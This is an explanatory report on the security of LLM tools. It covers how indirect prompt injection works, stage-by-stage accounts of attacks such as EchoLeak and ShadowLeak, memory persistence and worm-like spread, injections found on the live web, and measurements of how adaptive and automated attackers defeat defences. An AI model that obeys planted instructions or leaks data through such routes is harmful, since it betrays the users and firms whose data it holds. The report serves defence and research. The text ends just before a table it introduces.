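# Data security and cybersecurity of large language model tools, and who should set the standards that protect them

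## What an LLM tool is made of and what there is to protect

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model alone only produces text. Companies build software around it to make an LLM tool, which consists of the model and the instructions, stored data and connections that make it useful. Chatbots are LLM tools, and so are agents, which choose their own next steps and take actions such as sending email or running code. Much of the security of these tools is familiar, since they run on servers and hold passwords like any other software. The new security problem is that they read text written by strangers and may act on it.

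The subject raises two questions. The first is what can go wrong with an LLM tool, and how much of it the people who build and use the tool can prevent. The second is who should decide how much security is enough, since no tool is perfectly secure. Companies, standards bodies and governments all have some claim to make that decision.

### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm has bought its staff an LLM office assistant that can read an employee's mailbox, search the firm's shared drive and open web pages. One company wrote the assistant, a second runs the model, and a third, the cloud host, stores the firm's mail and files. A single company can fill several of these roles. Microsoft does so with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it describes as a combination of language models, its office programs, and the emails, chats and documents that the user already has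 permission to open.

When an employee types "summarise today's email", her request goes first to the orchestrator, an ordinary program on the software company's servers. The orchestrator then holds the request, her identity and a credential that gives access to her mailbox. The credential is probably worth more to a thief than any single email. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious add-ons for agents, notes that agents commonly keep credentials in a settings file on the device, and that an add-on inherits the agent's access to that file when it runs.

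The orchestrator then adds the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as to be brief, put deadlines first and give no tax advice. The software company holds this text, and users normally don't see it, but they can often extract it. A taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites research in which a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some pairings of model and dataset. Developers should therefore expect any password they put in the system prompt to be exposed.

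The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents and passing them to the model. Mail comes through a connector, a link through which the model can call another program or data source. The connector requests today's messages from the cloud host. Searching the shared drive takes more work. If one message contains a question about an engagement letter, a retriever turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for the stored passages whose numbers are closest. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats this process as a standard part of the design. The search needs an index, which is a second copy of the firm's documents in another form, and either the software company or the cloud host has to store it. Searching by meaning also exposes old mistakes in folder permissions. It will find a payroll file that an administrator left open to all staff,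 even if nobody has noticed it for years.

All this material goes into the context window, the text that the model receives at one time. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer writes a template with gaps and the program fills them with the user's query, a retrieved document or the conversation so far. The window for this request contains the system prompt, the employee's three words of instruction, the engagement letter and perhaps forty emails. Some of those emails come from clients and include their tax details, and others come from people nobody at the firm has met. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of how agents leak data, describes the window as one flat sequence in which privileged instructions and outside content sit together, so a sentence in an email can function as an instruction to the model. Most inserted items also leave a visible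 trace in the model's output. In programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, Xu and colleagues found that only 12–14% did not.

The orchestrator sends the whole window to the model provider, which then holds a copy of the day's mail at least until the model has answered. How the provider handles the copy afterwards depends mostly on the contract. In *Privacy and protections*, a page about Copilot Chat (a more limited product that uses the same orchestrator as Microsoft 365 Copilot), Microsoft promises not to train the underlying models on prompts and responses. It also keeps EU customers' model traffic inside its EU Data Boundary, while traffic from elsewhere may go to other countries when the nearest data centres are busy.

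The model may output a request for an action instead of a summary. For example, one email reports a delayed parcel and gives a link, and the model outputs a request to open it. The orchestrator opens the page, adds its text to the context window and sends everything to the model again. This loop continues until the summary is ready, and every call sends some data out of the firm. The website's owner learns that somebody opened the page and sees any data in the web address.

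When Copilot Chat searches the web, it generates a few words from the prompt and sends them to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, without the user's name or organisation. In Microsoft's example, a user writes that her company is considering acquiring a firm called Fabrikam, and Bing receives "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". The query can also include terms from an uploaded file. Microsoft handles the prompt as a data processor, on the customer's behalf, but it handles the search query as an independent controller, which means that it is itself responsible for that data, under separate terms.

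Before the employee sees her summary, the orchestrator writes a log. Copilot Chat stores both the prompt and the response in Exchange, Microsoft's mail system, for audits and legal discovery, and Microsoft tells users that their IT administrators can view them. The accounting firm now has a condensed version of the day's confidential mail in a second place, where different people can read it. The software company and the model provider may also keep their own logs.

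Finally, the assistant may write to its long-term memory, and a later retrieval step puts some of these entries into a new context window. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to track where an agent's memories came from, distinguishes entries that the surrounding program writes at the user's request from entries that the agent writes itself because it judged an observation worth keeping. Suppose the assistant notes that mail from a certain client should come first. The note may be based on the employee's habits or on a line in one of that client's emails, and a month later it will be hard to tell which. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), an analysis of open agent systems, counts the passage from memory into future sessions as a separate trust boundary because text that enters in one session can take effect in another.

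### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort failures by the property the tool has lost. Confidentiality means only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means data stay correct and the tool does what its rightful users intend. Availability means the tool works when those users need it.

If hidden text in an email makes the office assistant request a web address that contains a client's tax number, the site's owner can read the number and confidentiality is lost. Similar failures occur in commercial products. Okemwa (2026), in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reported that security researchers had found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that exposed company files and login codes.

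An integrity failure can cause harm without leaking any data. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, relayed a case from the security firm Barracuda in which an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the AI that would summarise it to add a false priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. An accountant who relies on the summary could wire money to the attacker without opening the email. Barracuda had also analysed a phishing campaign that targeted both the reader and her AI assistant in the same message, but did not say how widespread it was.

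Availability fails if the summary doesn't arrive in time for a filing deadline. An attacker can cause this with a short text that gives the model a long, pointless task or tells it that it is not allowed to use its search function. NIST lists both techniques. Availability can also fail without an attacker, such as when the model provider loses power.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, holds that a tool is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The office assistant has all three. The accounting firm never let it send email, but it can still send data out by opening a web page. Willison concedes that these criteria cover only data theft, so they would not help against the invoice email.

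In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) studied web applications with a model in the middle. They concluded that the weakness usually lies in a database or web service that places too much trust in the model's output, and that the model carries an attacker's influence to it. The choice of model still matters, because susceptibility varied substantially across the seven models in their experiment.

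### Prompt injection is different from a jailbreak

NIST lists a fourth aim of attackers, misuse enablement, which means getting a tool to produce what its owner has forbidden. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to do this. For example, an employee jailbreaks the office assistant if she uses an elaborate role-play to get it to write instructions that the model provider trained it to refuse. The employee is the attacker in this case, and she is breaking the provider's rules.

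Prompt injection attacks the application instead. Willison (2024), who complained that people kept confusing the two terms, reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, defines it as content that tries to redirect the agent but comes from a source with no authority to instruct it. The injection is indirect when the text is in material that the tool reads, such as an email or a web page. NIST points out that the user is often the victim of indirect injection.

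Jailbreaks and prompt injections partly overlap. NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user herself tries to override the developer's instructions, and similar wording can serve either attack. But a defence against one may not stop the other. The instruction "Add a reminder about the supplier's new bank details" breaks no safety rule, and the employee might have typed it herself, so a model that refused every dangerous request could still follow it when it came from a stranger.

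### Who controls what

Nobody controls the whole chain from the client's email to the finished summary. The table shows each party's position in the accounting example.

| Party | Can control | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trains the model; how long it keeps the text it receives | What the developer puts in the context window; what the assistant can reach |
| Application developer (the software company) | System prompt, connectors, memory, and which actions need a person's approval | The inside of the model; who writes to the employee |
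| Deployer (the accounting firm) | Whether to use the tool, which accounts it connects to, folder permissions | The developer's code; the provider's training |
| User (the employee) | What she asks for; whether she checks a summary before acting on it | What strangers send her; most of what happens between request and answer |
| Person the data is about (the client) | What he sends to the firm; any legal request to see or erase his data | Whether a tool reads his file, and where the copies go |

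The client has the weakest position, since he may not know that the assistant exists. Written rules divide the parties a little differently. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, distinguishes developers, "system operators", who put a system to use and maintain it, and "data custodians", who set permissions and policies for the data. One organisation can hold several roles at once. ETSI notes that if the accounting firm modified the assistant, it could count as both a provider and a deployer under the EU's AI Act. Data-protection law also assigns the separate roles of controller and processor.

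### Guidance, standards and law

The documents that set out what these parties should do differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice that any agency, company or association can publish and nobody has to follow. NIST, for example, describes its taxonomy of attacks as "voluntary guidance".

A technical standard is a specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. It too is voluntary. The EU's regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Standards differ from most guidance in the procedure used to produce them and in wording that lets an outsider check compliance. For example, ETSI writes that system operators "shall log system and user actions", where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" would mark a recommendation.

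A law binds everyone within its scope, including firms that never agreed to it, and a regulator or court can enforce it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, applies to the accounting firm.

A text can move from one of these categories towards another. ETSI's standard grew out of guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and a British government code of practice, as the UK public-sector news service wired-gov reported in January 2026. The British government planned to revise its code to match the standard. Contracts and laws can also give voluntary standards legal force. If the accounting firm writes ETSI's requirements into its contract with the software company, the company has to meet them. EU law goes further for certain standards and presumes that a product that meets them also meets the matching legal requirement.

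## How text that an LLM tool reads can take it over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. In both attacks, a program receives a command where it expects data. Language models lack the kind of reliable defense that databases have against this.

### Commands and data in a database

SQL is the language in which programs query a database. Suppose the accounting firm runs a web page where clients can look up their balance. The page builds its query by pasting whatever the client types between two quotation marks:

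`SELECT balance FROM clients WHERE name = '...'`

A client who types "Okafor" gets Okafor's balance. But in the command sent to the database, only quotation marks separate the name from the instructions, and a client can type a quotation mark too. The database then ends the name there and treats the rest of the input as part of the command. If the rest is a condition that is always true, the query returns every client's balance.

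The cure is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go:

`SELECT balance FROM clients WHERE name = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command before it reads any input. It receives the name separately and only compares it with the names in its table. A quotation mark is now just an odd character in a name, and the search finds nobody. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that no input can become an instruction under this arrangement.

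### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. Before text reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts them in one sequence. The system prompt, the employee's request and a stranger's email are all in that sequence, from which the model predicts the next token. A developer can add a warning before the email that its text is untrusted. But the warning is also made of tokens, and how likely the model is to follow it depends on its training.

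*SoK* defines indirect injection in terms of the context window, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is everything else, such as emails, web pages and results from other programs. The developer wants the model to obey s and u and to treat d only as material. In an indirect injection, the attacker places a text x somewhere in d so that the model treats x as an instruction with authority. Because a model's output can vary, the same x may work on one run and fail on the next, so the attacker looks for an x with a high probability of success.

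With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible texts of fifty tokens. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the number helps explain why David C distrusts filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording.

### The attack step by step

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text the tool will read, without using the tool themselves. They demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the web page a user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions in text on the page that the user couldn't see could change what the chatbot did.

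The attacker first puts an instruction where the tool will probably read it, such as on a web page or in an email. Later, the user asks for something ordinary, like a summary. The orchestrator fetches the attacker's text with everything else and adds it to the context window. The model then outputs what the instruction calls for, perhaps a request to open a certain web address. The orchestrator cannot tell whether the request originated with the user or the attacker, so it opens the address.

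Greshake and colleagues also found that an attacker may only have to state a goal, since the model could work out what to search for or how to persuade the user. The hidden text can also be very short, because it can direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the attack scales easily, because one poisoned page can affect every user whose tool reads it.

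### The confusable deputy

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy. In this older kind of flaw, a person with few permissions gets a program with broad permissions to use them on his behalf. For example, suppose a backup program can write to every folder. A trainee without access to the payroll file tells it to save his backup under the payroll file's name, and it overwrites the file. The usual fix is to check each request against the permissions of whoever made it.

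An email assistant is also a deputy, since it has the employee's permissions and reads text from strangers. The usual fix depends on knowing who made a request, but when the model outputs a request to open an address, that request may come from the employee's question, the eleventh email or a mixture of the two. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He concludes that developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful but cannot remove the risk, and that an LLM may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is intolerable.

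Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also writes that prompt injection cannot be solved once and then left alone. *SoK* reports broad agreement among researchers that it can at best be contained. That agreement is based on current models, though, and David C says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". Brodt and colleagues list research that tries to build the missing boundary between instructions and data, for example by encoding the two differently inside the model. If such a method became as dependable as the placeholder in a database query, David C's main premise would no longer hold.

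Some of the problem would probably remain even then. A database can store a client's name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it. The email's content therefore has to be able to affect the output, and it can mislead without containing any instruction. A model that never followed instructions from strangers could still repeat a stranger's false bank details as fact.

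A confused model does not always lead to harm. An assistant that has no way to send data out cannot send a client's tax number to an attacker, whatever the model outputs. The strongest designs that *SoK* surveys guarantee limits like this on where data and commands can go, but they leave the model as easy to confuse as before. A firm can therefore rule out particular harms, usually by giving up some of the tool's functions, so David C's conclusion is better supported for the model than for the whole tool.

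Where a firm relies on filters instead, attackers can keep trying, since sending even twenty emails costs almost nothing. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) criticizes products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance of at least one in twenty passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, however, and the model may still ignore an instruction that gets through.

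### The three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can use the untrusted content to give the tool instructions for stealing the private data. If the tool can't send data out, its answer appears only on the employee's screen and the attacker doesn't receive it.

A tool's ability to send data out is the hardest of the three to spot. Besides opening a web page, a tool may load an image or show the user a link, and the address of either can carry data. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless.

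Connectors make the combination more likely. Willison describes one for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, that met all three conditions by itself. It could open private code, publish changes, and read public comments, which any stranger can post. A user can also accidentally create the combination by connecting her mailbox through one company's connector and the web through another's.

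Willison lists fourteen cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to extract data. They cannot do the same when users combine tools themselves.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending one email. Researchers at Aim Security found it and told Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

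| Stage | What happened | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | An outsider's email reached the mailbox. It looked like an ordinary business request to a human reader. | Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection did not flag it |
| Retrieval | The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot fetched the email along with internal material. | Copilot did not keep outsiders' text apart from confidential text |
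| Packing | Copilot's answer included a web address with confidential data written into it. | The filter that removed outside links missed a less common way of writing them |
| Sending | The address was that of an image, which the chat window loaded automatically. | The employee had no link to click and so no chance to refuse |
| Exit | The request went through a Microsoft Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's site. | The list of approved sites blocked the attacker's site but allowed the Teams service |

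Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software with gaps. A better link filter would have stopped this version of the attack. Without the Teams service, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. Microsoft was therefore able to fix EchoLeak on its own servers by May 2025, even though models could still be confused. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack that used a similar gap in Agentforce, an agent product from the software company Salesforce. Agentforce's list of approved sites included an expired web domain that anybody could buy for $5.

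Microsoft published the flaw in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product. But the attack was a research demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no use against customers.

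The same analysis describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's web address. The agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so security software on the user's computer or office network might not have recorded it. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

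### How an attack can last and spread

Brodt and colleagues argue that these attacks have come to resemble malware, and they call them "promptware". They divide a full attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker's text enters the context window.
2. The text jailbreaks the model, if the model would otherwise refuse.
3. The text gets the model to find out which files and programs it can reach.
4. The instruction persists beyond the first session.
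5. The attacker gains a channel for sending new orders.
6. The attack spreads to other programs or users.
7. The tool does the intended harm, such as leaking data or running the attacker's code.

An attack can skip stages. EchoLeak, for example, needed no channel for new orders.

An instruction can persist in a mailbox, calendar or document store until a search retrieves it, or in long-term memory, which some tools add to every conversation. In a September 2024 demonstration, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data in later sessions. A month later, a researcher planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new commands, which the attacker could change at any time by editing the page.

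Connectors let an attack spread, because one tool's output can become another tool's input. Morris II, demonstrated in March 2024, was an email that made an assistant copy the email's instructions into the messages it sent, which could then affect the recipients' assistants in the same way. Another attack, demonstrated in December 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code. A calendar invitation to a Google Assistant user could operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had predicted both poisoned memory and email worms.

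Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 went through four or more stages, and their breakdown adds up to 22. None went through more than five. No case from 2023 reached four stages, while 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did.

The trend is less alarming than it looks. EchoLeak counts as a four-stage attack partly because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, which is a loose definition of persistence. The sample consists of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations, so the rise may reflect what researchers chose to attempt as much as what criminals do. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial impact to November 2024, when someone persuaded Freysa, an agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to pay out $47,000. That person wrote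 to the agent directly, so the attack was not an indirect injection.

Researchers were still finding such flaws in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four teams had compromised AI agents within ten days that month, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

### What people have found on the live web

Several teams have searched the public web for injections that other people put there. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for almost 4,000 known phrases and reviewed the matches, partly by hand. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources raised the total to 15,387.

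Only 13 of these were meant to steal data. The largest group, 8,894 injections, consisted mostly of instructions to output rubbish. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were traps for bots, such as an instruction that any AI filling in a form should include a certain word. (Some injections belong to more than one group.) About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing a sample of the injections. Small models reading plain text followed them most often, 8% of the time. The researchers did not test complete agents that can take actions.

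In April 2026, Google described a similar search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to make AI tools recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI tools away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base.

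In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a more determined case, a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. Unit 42 describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized", but it rates attacks by the attacker's intent, and it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad checker in use. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way.

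These findings show that people are attempting indirect injection, sometimes for money. They don't show how often it works, because an archived page can reveal a planted instruction but not whether any tool obeyed it. The searches also miss pages behind a login, unfamiliar wordings, and sites that show the injection only to AI visitors. Most importantly, they don't cover email, the entry point for EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the phishing campaign that Barracuda analysed. If an attack leaves as little trace as ShadowLeak could have, the victim may never find out. Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, since agents can now do more and attackers are automating their work.

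## How well models and filters resist hidden instructions

Developers have two main ways to make a model less likely to follow instructions from untrusted sources. They train the model to give those instructions less weight, and they run a separate classifier over incoming text to catch injections before they reach the main model. Both methods depend on a model's judgement, so both sometimes fail, and several large tests since 2025 have measured how often.

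### Training a model to rank its instructions

The usual training method relies on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the text in the context window by its source. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which the system prompt ranks above the user's request, and text returned by other programs ranks below both. Software labels each piece of text with its source, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. An email to the accounting firm's assistant has the lowest rank, so the model should treat a request for client files in that email as part of its content, not as an instruction.

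Training makes the model tend to respect the ranking, but no program enforces it. The ranking also leaves room for error, because an employee may legitimately tell the assistant to do whatever a client's email asks.

In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to list every instruction in the context window and check each against the system prompt before answering. On average, the models resisted between 90.9% and 98.0% of attacks, depending on the type of harm. But the attacks came from seven established methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker who studies this defence and looks for a way around it.

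OpenAI tries to prepare its models for such attackers through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. It was already using automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent when it published OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. Each round of training goes roughly like this:

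1. The training software picks a task, such as answering a question from an inbox, and a place in it where an outsider could plausibly write.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data. It drafts a text, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject any text that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach.
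4. The defender does the task with the final text in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
5. The software adjusts both models according to their rewards.

The defender has to finish the task because a model that refused everything would be very hard to attack but useless. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once. This took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of an OpenAI production model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

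### Filtering text before the model receives it

A classifier for prompt injection is usually a small model that scores how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack. The developer chooses a threshold, and the tool withholds text that scores above it. Google combines such classifiers with adversarial training of its Gemini models. Google tells users that when Gemini flags an email, it may omit that email from a summary or decline to answer.

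A developer can add a filter without retraining the main model, but the threshold for flagging a message is hard to set. Suppose the accounting firm has fifty employees who each receive forty emails a day. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages would withhold twenty of them a day, probably far more than the number of attacks. Raising the threshold would release those messages, along with attacks that look like ordinary business mail. The EchoLeak email, which looked like ordinary business mail, got past Microsoft's classifier.

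### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers used to test most defences with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, revising each attack according to how the defence responded. They used several kinds of automated search and an online competition with more than 500 participants. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defences.

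| Type of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks (StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers) | 96% for MetaSecAlign; every case tested for the other two |
| Input classifiers (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
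| Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about (Data Sentinel, MELON) | Above 80% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

Standard fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, so the rise to 96% came from changing the attacks. On a subset of the scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

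Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attacker's computing power. They also gave the attacker the classifiers' confidence scores, which an outsider often wouldn't have. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. The tests differed too much between defences for the table to serve as a ranking.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most injections on the public web are probably unsophisticated at present, since researchers found thousands of them just by searching for known phrases. Nasr and colleagues also drew a lesson about training from image recognition, where models became meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks during training. Self-play comes much closer to this than training on a fixed collection of attacks.

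### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could write in one place, such as the body of an email, and had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In most scenarios they also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer.

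Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think that the way a developer trains a model matters more than the model's general ability.

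The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who breaks a strong model may therefore be able to break many weaker ones with little extra effort.

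The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could read the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack. But participants could not continue an attack over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, but that holds only for attackers of similar skill. When OpenAI later recreated the competition's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and human attackers in 13%, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the project.

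### One attempt and many attempts

In the competition, Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but attackers broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). These figures are consistent because a per-attempt rate divides successes by total attempts, while a per-scenario rate counts a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds. The per-scenario rate therefore rises as attackers make more attempts. A per-attempt rate from one study is not comparable with a per-scenario rate from another.

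Success rates per attempt also depend on which attacks are used. Against Opus 4.5, 0.5% of the participants' attempts succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the rerun attacks, all of which had already worked on some model. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

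The calculation for a filter that misses 5% of attacks also works for a model that resists 99.5% of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5%, the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 200 attempts. It passes one half at the 139th.

The competition shows that real attempts are far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or some 324 per scenario, and broke 35% of the scenarios. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80%. Participants did not spread their effort evenly, and some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will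 have broken only about 10% of them.

Figures for repeated attacks on Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, show the same pattern. The Opus 4.6 results, reported by VentureBeat, come from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. The tests used an agent that operates a graphical interface, without additional safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
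|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, because someone who sees why one text failed can write a better one. The formula can give a result that is too high or too low for a particular tool, so it is best treated as a warning about small percentages.

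### Automated attackers in 2026

Training with GPT-Red made OpenAI's models much harder to attack. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one difficult class of direct injections, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When OpenAI reran attacks that people had written for the Gray Swan competition, GPT-5.6 resisted them all, though the automatic grader wrongly counted one as a success.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the text comes from the user or developer. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks in training. Results were weaker, though still good, for instructions hidden in outside material. In the recreated competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. On particularly hard attacks and types of task kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge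 that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and with attacks over several turns.

GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel a customer's order.

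By autumn 2026, people were having little success against the best models. Fewer than 1% of the attacks from the Gray Swan competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Its sixteen agents share notes and their best results while looking for a text that works, and together they can make up to 320 tries per scenario.

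The attacker's goals in the 100 scenarios are harmless. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record blood-pressure readings. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model obeys instructions from the wrong source, and a model might refuse a harmful instruction only because it recognises the harm. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google normally puts around Gemini. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

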